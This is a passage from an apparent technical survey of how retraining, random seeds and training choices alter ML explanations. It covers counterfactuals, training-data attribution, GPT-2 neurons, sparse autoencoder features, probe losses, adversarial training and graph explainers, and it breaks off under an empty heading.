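Like scores for input features, other kinds of explanation can change when the network is retrained. These include counterfactuals, which describe a change that would reverse a decision, training-data attribution, which identifies the training examples that influenced a prediction, and descriptions of neurons or features inside the network.

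### Counterfactuals that fail on a retrained model

For a model $F$, an input $x$ and a desired class $c$, a counterfactual is usually the closest input that the model puts in that class:

$$x_c = \arg\min_{x' :\, F(x') = c} \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

The distance $\lVert x_c - x \rVert$ measures how much the counterfactual $x_c$ changes the input $x$. A bank might tell a rejected applicant how much more income would have led to approval, but it may have retrained its model by the time the applicant reapplies.

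In the earlier loan example, one training run produced a model that used only income, and another produced one that used only income tax. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose predicted repayment is at least average, and an applicant is one standard deviation below the mean on both features. For the income model, the closest approved input has average income and unchanged tax. The tax model scores this input −0.98 and rejects it. Both models would approve an input with average income and average tax, so a counterfactual that kept the usual relation between the two features would have remained valid after retraining.

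A counterfactual for one model can also fail on another that relies on the same features, because the smallest change that flips the prediction ends right at the decision boundary. If retraining moves the boundary by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, a counterfactual at a distance $d$ beyond the old boundary fails with probability $\Phi(-d/s)$, which is 50% at the boundary, 16% at $d = s$ and 2% at $d = 2s$.

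Earlier research on simpler models therefore recommended counterfactuals farther from the original input. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, prove that this distance reliably indicates whether a counterfactual will stay valid after retraining only if the model is linear. The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of many flat pieces, and moving a counterfactual away from one piece may bring it closer to another.

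They tested this on six tabular datasets. For each one, they trained a base network, generated counterfactuals for the validation cases, and then trained 100 networks with new seeds. They trained another 100 from the original initial weights, each with one randomly chosen training example left out. The invalidation rate is the share of retrained networks that classify the counterfactual differently from the base network. The table gives the average rates for counterfactuals chosen to minimise Euclidean distance, before and after they applied their remedy, Stable Neighbor Search (SNS).

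| Dataset | One example removed | New seed | New seed, with SNS | Cost before SNS | Cost after SNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 4.49 | 6.23 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 2.65 | 4.68 |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 1.71 |
| Seizure | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 8.23 | 9.60 |
| Cardiotocography | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
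| Warfarin dosing | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

A counterfactual from the base network failed on between 30% and 77% of the networks with new seeds. Other methods of searching for a small change gave failure rates from 9% to 94%. The size of the change explained little of this variation, with an $R^2$ between 0.01 and 0.17. On the Taiwanese data, for example, one method found counterfactuals with much smaller changes, averaging 0.75, and only 24% of them failed.

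SNS starts from an existing counterfactual and searches nearby for a point where the model is confident and its output changes slowly. The motivation is a theorem about networks in which only the last layer changes. It bounds how much the average gradient near a point can change, and the bound is smaller where the network's output is less steep. In practice, the search maximises

$$\int_0^1 \sigma(t x')\, dt$$

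where $\sigma$ is the predicted probability of the desired class and $t x'$ moves along the line from the zero vector to the candidate $x'$. This objective measures the output only along that line, so it doesn't rule out a steep drop in another direction. The theorem doesn't bound the invalidation rate either, so the case for SNS rests on the measured rates.

Those rates are good, but the new counterfactuals require larger changes to the input. On HELOC the changes were more than fifteen times as large, which could turn a feasible change into an unrealistic one for a borrower. An alternative method that searches for counterfactuals resembling real data had failure rates of 1% to 35% with new seeds. It did slightly better than SNS on the seizure data, but usually required larger changes.

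A counterfactual that fails after retraining was still correct for the original model. SNS uses a larger change than that model requires so that the counterfactual also works for most retrained models. This suits an applicant who wants to know what to do, but an auditor who wants to locate the current model's decision boundary needs the smallest change.

### The effect of one training example

Training-data attribution asks how a prediction would change if the training data were different. The usual definition compares the loss on a test case $z$ with and without one training example $z_j$:

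$$\tau(z_j, z) = L(z; \theta_{\setminus j}) - L(z; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ are the weights after training on all the data, and $\theta_{\setminus j}$ are the weights after training without $z_j$. A positive $\tau$ means that the example helped. Retraining for every example takes too long on large datasets, so most methods approximate $\tau$. Influence functions estimate how the weights that minimize the training loss would change if the example counted slightly less. Simpler methods measure how similar the loss gradients of the training example and the test case are.

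The two sets of weights also differ by chance. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) compared the effect of an example with this noise in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They trained small convolutional networks on 150 images of three handwritten digits and on 500 CIFAR-10 images. They trained ten times on the full data and ten times for each example removed, keeping the last five checkpoints of each run. They tested whether each example's average effect on each test image differed from zero. The table gives the average p-values for actual retraining and for two approximations. A high value means that the effects are hard to distinguish from noise.

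| Data | What varied between runs | Actual retraining | Influence functions | Cosine of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Initial weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| Digits | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initial weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

Varying the initial weights added more noise than varying the batch order, as it did for input attributions on tabular data. Attributions were also noisier for larger models. When only the batch order varied, the average p-value for the digits was 0.025 for a two-layer network, 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer. Some pairs of training and test images had a consistent effect in most experiments, but they were rare. Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attributions only for such pairs.

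The average p-values are imprecise measures of significance. If no example had any effect, an exact test would give p-values averaging 0.5, so an average of 0.692 means the test was too conservative. One likely reason is that runs with and without an example started from the same weights, but the test compared every run with every other. Comparing only runs with the same starting weights would have removed much of the noise. That comparison would be useful to a developer who can fix the seed, but not for predicting what happens when the seed changes.

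The cosine of the gradients looks far more reliable than actual retraining, and Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. In their digits experiment with varying initial weights, none of the approximations' average scores correlated with the true average effects.

### Influence as a change in a distribution

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that removing one example is a noisy but valid test of an attribution method. If an example's average effect is a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, detecting it with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 1,570 independent runs with the example and as many without it. A method's predictions could therefore match the average effects perfectly and still correlate poorly with the results of a few retrainings.

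One approach treats training as drawing a model at random and defines a training example's influence as the difference between the distribution of models trained with it and the distribution of models trained without it. This difference can be measured by the change in mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but greatly increased the spread between runs, so a ranking by average effect would have missed the neighbour's importance.

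One method estimates the effect of removing training examples without retraining. It takes a sample of models trained on the full data and uses influence functions to shift each model's weights. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the method identified examples whose removal would reduce the variance of an output while hardly changing its mean, and retraining confirmed this. Developers could use it to find data that make a model less repeatable.

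Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, instead ask how easily a statistical test could tell models trained with an example from models trained without it. They compare two harmful examples whose removal raises accuracy by the same average amount, 0.1 percentage points. Removing the first gives that gain in every run, while removing the second gives a gain of 1 point in one run out of ten. Someone who trains once would usually notice only the consistent gain, but someone who trains ten times and keeps the best model has a 65% chance of seeing the larger one.

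Their score $\mu$ is the distance between the means of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 that are as hard to tell apart as the two distributions being compared. They prove that the effect of many similar training steps approaches this normal case, so a single number is enough to rank examples. To save time, their algorithm collects gradient similarities at many points in one training run instead of retraining the model. It therefore measures variation within a run directly, and variation between seeds only indirectly.

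They tested the scores on three fine-tuning runs of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, after adding 50 biased instructions about each of two topics to the training data. For one topic, the new method ranked more than 60% of the biased instructions in the top fifth, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities. Over all the data, the standard deviation of an example's score between runs, divided by its mean, was on average 64% lower than for LESS. Some of this advantage may come from the measure, because dividing by a mean near zero makes small changes look large, and LESS gave one biased instruction a score of 0.04, while the new method gave it 2.64. Comparing the rankings from different runs would avoid this problem. The higher detection rate is better evidence that the scores are useful than the lower variation is.

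Different attribution methods can disagree even without training noise. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a logistic regression on clothing images, which does not vary with the seed. It ranks training examples by the effect of taking one extra training step on each example, and again by the effect of fully re-optimising the model with slightly more weight on that example. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated. The paper defines influence as an expected change over training randomness, but stresses that it also depends on which output is measured, how the data are changed and how the model is retrained.

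In *Responsibility*, Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022) explain a single training run instead of averaging over runs. They record how much each example changes each weight during training. To explain a prediction, they find the most active weight and name the example that changed it most. They expect a different answer after every retraining and consider this a strength, because the explanation reflects how that specific model was trained. But such an explanation offers little guidance on which examples to remove before training a new model.

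### Neurons in networks with different seeds

Studies of a network's internal parts must also separate the network's seed from the explainer's. Comparing individual neurons requires no trained explainer, so only the network's seed matters. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2, an early language model, that had the same design and training data but different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) through the copies and looked for pairs of neurons that were active on the same tokens. For each neuron $i$ in one copy, they computed

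$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m} \left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{\,m}\right)$$

where $\rho_{ij}^m$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ in copy $m$. The second term, $\bar\rho$, is the same correlation after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of copy $m$. Subtracting it removes the similarity that would arise even if single neurons had no special role.

Only 1,253 of the medium-sized model's 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, had a value above 0.5, compared with 4.2% in the small model. These shared neurons usually had a clear meaning. For example, one was active in medical text, and another almost only after a comma. Most neurons had no close counterpart, so an explanation that refers to a particular neuron will usually not apply to a retrained network.

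Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines the threshold, and the result depends heavily on it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that 11.3% of the small model's neurons were shared at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. They compared copies in pairs, while Gurnee and colleagues averaged over four copies, so their figures are not exactly comparable.

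Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off all the shared neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others changed them very little. The others make up about 94% of the neurons, so this result is surprising and needs replication. If it holds, these layers affect the model's predictions mainly through the shared neurons.

Two networks can contain the same information even if few of their neurons match. Suppose one network has four neurons that each represent a different one of four independent features, and another has four neurons that each combine all four features in equal proportions, with different signs. No neuron in one group has a correlation above 0.5 with any neuron in the other, but the activity of either group can be calculated exactly from that of the other. Researchers need to look for combinations of neurons to find what such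 networks have in common.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

A sparse autoencoder looks for such combinations. It is a small network trained to rebuild another network's internal vector $x$ from a few active features:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b))\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it. The autoencoder's width is its number of features. Training two autoencoders on the same network with different seeds changes only the explainer, so differences between them are not learner variance.

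Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the seed affects which features an autoencoder finds. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses their method, which counts features from two autoencoders as matching if the cosine similarity between their directions exceeds 0.7. A stricter version also requires the encoder weights to match.

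In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained pairs of autoencoders on vectors from a Google model that represents each text as 3,072 numbers. The autoencoders in each pair had the same settings but different random seeds.

| Width | Active features per text ($k$) | Features matched between seeds | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
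| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of matching features falls as the autoencoder grows, but their number rises. Peng and colleagues explain this with a theory in which the network's vectors combine a fixed set of basic features. They prove that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder recovers the most common of these features, and that wider autoencoders recover more of them. Rarer features can therefore still differ between seeds. In line with the theory, features that were active on more texts were more likely to reappear in wider autoencoders.

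The experiment does not isolate the effect of width, because $k$ also doubled for the widest autoencoder. It covers one pair of seeds at each width, and the vectors come from a model that represents whole texts rather than the layers of a model that generates text. The threshold is also lenient, because two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart, although unrelated random directions in 3,072 dimensions would almost never reach that cosine.

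An average over one pair also doesn't show whether the same features reappear each time. An average of 54.5% could mean that 54.5% of the features always reappear and the rest never do. It could also mean that every feature has an independent 54.5% chance of reappearing in each run, in which case only about 0.4% would reappear in all of nine further runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) distinguishes these cases by training many autoencoders and estimating how often each feature from one of them reappears in the others. An explanation could then rely on features that appear in nearly every run.

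Two features with similar directions may have different effects on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing one feature of a matched pair changes the network's output in the same way as removing the other. In DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, the share of pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside cosine matches, because researchers often use features to change a model's behaviour as well as to describe it.

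### Circuits

A circuit is a part of a network that can reproduce the network's behaviour on a task when the rest is switched off. More than one part may meet this definition. Suppose a network must answer yes only when two inputs are both 1. It has two hidden units that each output 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, and it answers yes when their sum is at least 0.5. Either unit alone gives the right answer every time, so the network contains two equally small circuits. A search that stops at the first circuit it finds may report either one, depending on the order in which it examines the units. Switching off one unit at a time would leave the network's answers unchanged, which would suggest that neither unit matters.

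Retraining is another source of variation because a new network may solve the task by a different method. Gurnee and colleagues cite research that found several algorithms for the same task in small networks. They say the evidence on whether networks converge on the same mechanisms is mixed.

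## Training choices that change the quality of explanations

Changing the random seed alters explanations in no particular direction, but other training choices consistently raise or lower the same explainer's scores on tests of explanation quality. For images, these tests mostly measure localisation, which is how much of an attribution falls on the object or abnormality that defines the label. A high localisation score indicates a good explanation only if the model relies on that object or abnormality, and most of the tests don't check whether it does.

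### Retraining only the last layer

In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) compared image networks that differed in less than a tenth of their weights. They froze trained networks and fitted a new classification layer, called a probe, to the frozen features. They trained one probe with ordinary cross-entropy and the other with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Any difference between the two probes' explanations must come from that last layer.

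The frozen networks had been trained in five ways. One method used labelled photographs, and another, CLIP, used images with captions. The other three (MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO) used unlabelled photographs and trained the network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image. The explanation methods included layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), integrated gradients, LIME and Grad-CAM.

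The main test joins nine photographs of different classes into a three-by-three grid. The explainer assigns attribution to the pixels for one of the nine classes, and the score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the photograph of that class. Attribution spread evenly over the grid would score 11.1%.

### A shift that leaves the probabilities unchanged

Let $a$ be the vector of frozen features for an image and $w_c$ the probe's weights for class $c$. The class score is $w_c \cdot a$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Adding one vector $v$ to the weights of every class has no effect on them:

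$$\frac{e^{(w_c+v)\cdot a}}{\sum_k e^{(w_k+v)\cdot a}} = \frac{e^{v\cdot a}\, e^{w_c\cdot a}}{e^{v\cdot a}\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot a}} = \frac{e^{w_c\cdot a}}{\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot a}}$$

Cross-entropy depends only on these probabilities, so it can't distinguish the shifted probe from the original. The attributions do change. For LRP, integrated gradients and several other methods, the map $A_c$ for a class is a weighted sum of the maps $M_d$ for the individual features, so the shift adds the same map to every class's explanation:

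$$A_c = \sum_d w_{cd}\, M_d, \qquad A'_c = A_c + \sum_d v_d\, M_d$$

Suppose an image has a cat on the left and a dog on the right. The table gives the total attribution on each half before and after two shifts.

| | Map for "cat" (left, right) | Map for "dog" (left, right) | Positive attribution on the right animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 100% |
| 3 added to each half | 6, 2 | 2, 6 | 75% |
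| 30 added to each half | 33, 29 | 29, 33 | 53% |

All three probes give the same probabilities, but the localisation score falls almost to 50%, the score an evenly spread map would get. The "cat" map minus the "dog" map is (4, −4) in every row, so explaining the difference between two class scores instead of a single score would remove the ambiguity without retraining.

Gairola and colleagues built two real probes that differ only by such a shift. LRP scored 65.7% on the grid test with one and 11.9% with the other. The two probes produce identical probabilities, whereas Black and colleagues' theorem about arbitrary gradients only required two classifiers to predict the same labels. Each attribution describes the class score of its own probe, so neither is wrong.

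Binary cross-entropy removes this freedom because it turns each score into a probability separately. With $\sigma$ as the logistic function and $t_c$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_c \big[t_c \log \sigma(w_c\cdot a) + (1-t_c)\log(1-\sigma(w_c\cdot a))\big]$$

A wrong class with a score of −3 adds 0.05 to the loss. Raising all the scores by 3 increases that to 0.69, so training discourages raising all the scores together.

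The derivation shows that cross-entropy doesn't determine the shift, but leaves open which shift a trained probe will have. Under plain gradient descent, the updates sum to zero across classes, so the average of the class weights stays at its random starting value, much as part of the initial weights survives training in linear regression. Gairola and colleagues used Adam, which rescales the steps and so lets the average drift. They hypothesise that the shift explains why cross-entropy probes localise poorly. Applying different shifts to a trained cross-entropy probe would show how much of the localisation gap they account for.

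### Gains from the loss and from deeper probes

The gap itself is large. The table gives the grid scores for LRP on ResNet-50 networks.

| How the frozen network learned | Cross-entropy probe | Binary cross-entropy probe |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs | 9% | 32% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |

Accuracy changed by at most 0.8 percentage points in the four cases other than CLIP. Integrated gradients and LIME also localised better with binary cross-entropy for every kind of pre-training. Grad-CAM and the product of input and gradient did not improve consistently on ordinary networks trained without labels. In another test, which deletes the lowest-scored pixels and checks whether the prediction holds, only LRP gave consistently better results on ordinary networks.

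Some of the smaller gains may not come from the loss. One explainer used for vision transformers, attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices of the frozen network, so the probe should not affect its maps. Yet its grid score was 0.4 to 4.8 points higher with binary cross-entropy. Gairola and colleagues chose the most confidently classified photographs separately for each model, so the two probes may have been tested on different grids. This could also explain gains of a few points with other explainers, but not gains of 18 to 40 points.

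They conclude that the training of the last layer matters much more than the kind of pre-training. The LRP scores don't support this, because they range from 32% to 92% for binary cross-entropy alone. More narrowly, they found that no kind of pre-training did best with every explainer.

They also replaced the single-layer probe with two or three layers, because features learned without labels may not separate the classes linearly. Ordinary extra layers raised accuracy on ImageNet but often lowered the grid score, while B-cos layers raised both. A B-cos layer multiplies each output by a power of the cosine between the input and the weights. When that power is 1, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces half the usual output. This favors weights that closely match the features of a class. With a three-layer B-cos probe on DINO features, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.1%, and the grid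 score for integrated gradients rose from 70% to 89%.

### Larger and pre-trained networks

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested whether explanations are better for larger networks. They compared 11 networks with 7 million to 303 million weights: four sizes of ResNet, three of DenseNet and two of vision transformer, plus pre-trained versions of one ResNet and one DenseNet. They trained each network with three seeds on three two-class tasks, one using photographs of pets and two using chest X-rays, for COVID-19 and pneumothorax.

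They compared the maps from five explainers against masks that outlined the animal or the abnormality. Their main score is the share of a map's $K$ highest-scored pixels that lie inside the mask, where $K$ is the number of pixels the mask covers. A random map's average score equals the share of the image that the mask covers. The table compares this baseline with the range of scores over the 11 networks. AUC measures how well a network ranks positive cases above negative ones, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

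| Dataset | AUC | Share of image inside the mask | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.98–1.00 | 0.181 | 0.20–0.24 | 0.20–0.35 |
| Pets | 0.85–1.00 | 0.297 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.31–0.46 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.77–0.87 | 0.014 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.01–0.02 |

Most of the scores are only slightly above chance, so size can make little difference to them. Cedro and Chlebus describe the pneumothorax scores as near zero, but even a random map would score only 0.014. Their second score, which also checks whether negative attribution falls outside the mask, stayed close to its chance level of 0.5 for the gradient methods.

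Of 90 tests for an effect of network size, 42 showed a significant difference, and the largest network in the family ranked first in 11 of those 42. Families had two to four members, so if size did not affect the ranking, the largest would rank first in about 10 to 21 of the 42. The results give no sign that larger networks receive better explanations, and little sign that they receive worse ones.

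The tests treat 600 images per network as independent, although they come from only three training runs. On the COVID-19 X-rays, Grad-CAM scored 0.22 for DenseNet-121 and 0.29 for DenseNet-169, but the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.05 for each. Some of the significant differences may be due to particular training runs rather than network size.

Pre-training also had mixed results. Half of 60 tests found a significant difference, and pre-trained networks did better in 15 of those 30. But 14 of the 30 involved a DenseNet, pre-trained on chest X-rays, that had failed to converge on the task in question. The other 16 divide by dataset:

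- On the pet photographs, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet did better than one trained from scratch in all four significant comparisons. Its Grad-CAM score was 0.46, against 0.37.
- On the COVID-19 X-rays, it did better in four of six.
- On the pneumothorax X-rays, no pre-trained network did better in any of six, including the DenseNet pre-trained on other chest X-rays.

Pre-training on the same type of image seems to help with photographs, but it did not help with X-rays in this study. The X-ray result is weak evidence, though, because the pneumothorax scores were so close to chance.

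### Brain scans with lesions in known places

Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) found in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* that pre-training on similar images clearly improved explanations. They took brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five bright spots to each slice as artificial lesions. The spots in a slice were either all round or all irregular, and their shape was the label, so the researchers knew exactly which pixels distinguished the classes.

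They started from two versions of VGG-16, a convolutional network, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs and the other to tell male from female brains in scans without lesions. They fine-tuned one to five blocks of layers in each and froze the others, trained each setting with 15 random seeds, and kept the most accurate networks. Like Cedro and Chlebus, they measured the share of the highest-scored pixels that lie inside the mask, which here covers the lesions.

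The networks pre-trained on photographs were more accurate, but when Oliveira and colleagues compared networks of similar accuracy, those pre-trained on brain scans had better explanations with every explainer. The difference was especially large when most layers stayed frozen. The researchers suggest that features learned for objects such as cats and dogs remain in the network and interfere with explainers that pass activity backwards through it. For example, deconvolution, an early method of this kind, produced a regular grid over the whole brain when the network was pre-trained on photographs.

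The design has an advantage over the X-ray comparison by Cedro and Chlebus, because the lesions were easy to classify and the explainers could often find them. But it covers only one architecture, and the brain-scan network was trained on the same collection of scans that supplied the backgrounds for the lesions, a close match that a hospital would rarely have.

### Training against adversarial changes

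Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand small input changes chosen to cause errors. At each step, an algorithm searches for the image change that raises the loss most, without changing any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$, and the network trains on the altered image. The trained network's gradient maps usually concentrate on fewer pixels than those of a network trained without these changes.

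A linear model with score $w \cdot x$ shows why. To lower the score as much as possible, an attacker moves every feature by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which reduces the score by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Training to withstand the attack therefore penalises the sum of the absolute weights, as the lasso does, and tends to set unhelpful weights to zero. If the limit applied instead to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the reduction would be $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. Penalising this shrinks the weights but does not particularly favour setting them to zero.

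Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended this argument to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They let the number of examples and units grow while $\epsilon$ and the weight decay shrink at matched rates. Among the classifiers with the lowest expected loss, training then favours one that minimises

$$\int \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]$$

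The first term is the sum of absolute gradients, averaged over the data. In the second, $[f]$ is the smallest weight penalty among networks of any width that compute $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to $\epsilon$. The proof covers two classes and a close variant of adversarial training, and it assumes that training finds the minimum.

Results on deeper networks match the theory. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Lunk and colleagues found that gradients became sparser as $\epsilon$ grew, and that even a small $\epsilon$ made them sparser with little loss of accuracy. Neither a limit on Euclidean length nor weight decay made them sparser.

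Sparser attributions aren't necessarily more stable between training runs. In the earlier example with two identical features, the absolute weights sum to 2 in both runs, so the penalty doesn't favor either set of weights. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the average sparsity hardly varied over five seeds, but this doesn't show that the same pixels received high scores each time.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes) and compared several kinds of explanation quality. The table gives results for ordinary training, then adversarial training. The Gini index of the input gradient is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the attribution. The removal score for integrated gradients is higher when removing the pixels with the highest attribution damages the prediction more.

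| Dataset | Accuracy | Gini index | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% → 79.9% | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% → 80.5% | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% → 70.8% | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.33 → 0.40 |

The maps also changed less when the researchers added noise to the images. However, adversarial training did slightly worse on all three datasets on relative output stability, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the network's output. Adversarial training makes the output change less, so this ratio can rise even if the explanation changes no more than before. The worse scores are therefore weak evidence that the explanations became less stable.

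Bhusal and colleagues then added a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training. This recovered part of the lost output stability, most clearly on Fashion-MNIST, and kept most of the sparsity. They also asked 65 graduate students to rate gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from 1 to 5. Trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with blurring. The more trusted networks were about ten percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones.

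*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* provides stronger evidence that adversarial training improves gradients. It trains new networks on images that keep only the highest-scored or only the lowest-scored pixels, then compares their accuracy. The highest-scored pixels should be more useful for predicting the label. On photographs of house numbers with 10% of the pixels kept, gradients of adversarially trained networks did 10 to 30 points better on this test than those of ordinary networks. A larger $\epsilon$ strengthened the effect on all four datasets. The test requires no mask, so gradients don't automatically score well for outlining an object.

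### Accuracy as a guide to explanation quality

Whether accuracy predicts explanation quality depends on what else differs between the networks. Oliveira and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two across their fine-tuned networks. Only the least fine-tuned networks had accuracy of 90% or less. A network that can't tell round lesions from irregular ones may not have learned to use the lesions, and if it hasn't, no explanation can correctly show that it uses them.

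Among networks that already perform well, accuracy is a much weaker guide to the quality of explanations. The two losses in the probe experiments gave almost equal accuracy but very different localisation, and adding ordinary layers improved accuracy but often harmed localisation. On the COVID-19 X-rays, the network with the lowest AUC had the best Grad-CAM score. Adversarial training lowered accuracy but improved the results of most tests of the gradients.

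Individual explanations can be poor even when the average score is good. Oliveira and colleagues looked only at the 2,371 test slices that all their networks classified correctly. For every explainer, the scores for individual slices ranged from very good to very poor. A doctor who reads one heat map therefore can't infer its quality from the network's accuracy or from a correct diagnosis.

### What a localisation score rewards

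Suppose a classifier recognises boats mainly by the water around them. In one photograph, the boat covers 30% of the image and contributes 20% of the classifier's score, while the water contributes the rest. A perfectly accurate attribution would put 20% of its total on the boat, less than the 30% that an even spread would put there. An edge detector that ignores the model could outline the boat and get a much higher localisation score. If the developers retrained the classifier to rely on the boat itself, the attribution's localisation score would rise even though the explainer was no more accurate.

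A low score can therefore mean that the model relies on the wrong part of the image, that the explainer describes the model badly, or both. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that their pneumothorax networks may use cues outside the marked area, such as imaging artefacts. If so, some low-scoring maps may be correct and useful as warnings. They also point out that the masks may leave out context that doctors use, and that slight errors of position lower the score a lot when the masks are as small as those for pneumothorax. Covering the marked area and checking whether the prediction changes would help separate these possibilities, although covered X-rays differ from those the networks were trained on.

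The grid test avoids part of the problem, because the whole photograph counts as the right place. Attribution on the water still earns full credit if it falls in the boat's photograph. The test measures whether an explanation distinguishes one class from another, but it can't show whether the model uses the object or its surroundings. Tests with boxes drawn around objects can give different results. Gairola and colleagues found that ordinary extra layers gave lower grid scores on ImageNet but better agreement with object boxes on COCO, a set of everyday scenes.

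Even artificial lesions do not fully determine what a correct explanation of the model would be. All the lesions in a slice have the same type, so a network could classify the slice from one lesion and ignore the others. With three to five lesions of equal size, a perfect explanation of that network would score only about 20–33%. The network might also use healthy tissue to estimate how bright a spot would have been without the lesion. Those pixels carry no information about the label on their own but improve the prediction, and the score counts any attribution to them as an error. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility and call such pixels suppressor variables.

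The researchers still prefer artificial lesions to outlines drawn by experts. Experts may overlook a real pattern that a network has found, or mark an area because of a mistaken belief about the disease. An explainer could then get a lower score even though it correctly shows what the network uses. With artificial lesions, the researchers at least know what separates the classes, even if they don't know which part of it a given network uses.

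## Whether an explainer of a fixed graph network can reach the best explanation

A network's training affects how good its explanations are, so an explainer that cannot change the network may be at a disadvantage. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) argues that all post-hoc explanation has this disadvantage and that developers should train the predictor and the explainer together. Its argument is about graph neural networks, where an explanation is usually a part of the input graph.

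### Graphs and explanatory subgraphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network gives each node a vector, and each layer updates that vector by combining it with the vectors of the node's neighbours. To classify a whole graph, the network adds up or averages the node vectors and applies ordinary layers to the result. An explainer usually scores the edges, and the highest-scored edges form the explanatory subgraph.

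GNNExplainer, a widely used method, works on one graph at a time. It gives each edge a random starting weight between 0 and 1, then uses gradient descent to shrink the total weight while keeping the network's prediction the same. PGExplainer trains a small network on many graphs to predict the edge weights, and can then explain new graphs without further training. GraphMask also trains a network for this purpose, but penalizes the number of edges differently. All three methods add randomness beyond that from training the graph network.

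Tests of these methods often use two datasets, BA-2Motifs and Mutag. In BA-2Motifs, each random graph has a small pattern, called a motif, attached. The motif is a house (a square with a triangular roof) in one class and a cycle of five nodes in the other. Mutag contains molecules labelled by whether they cause genetic mutations, and its reference explanations are the chemical groups NO₂ and NH₂.

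### The most informative subgraph

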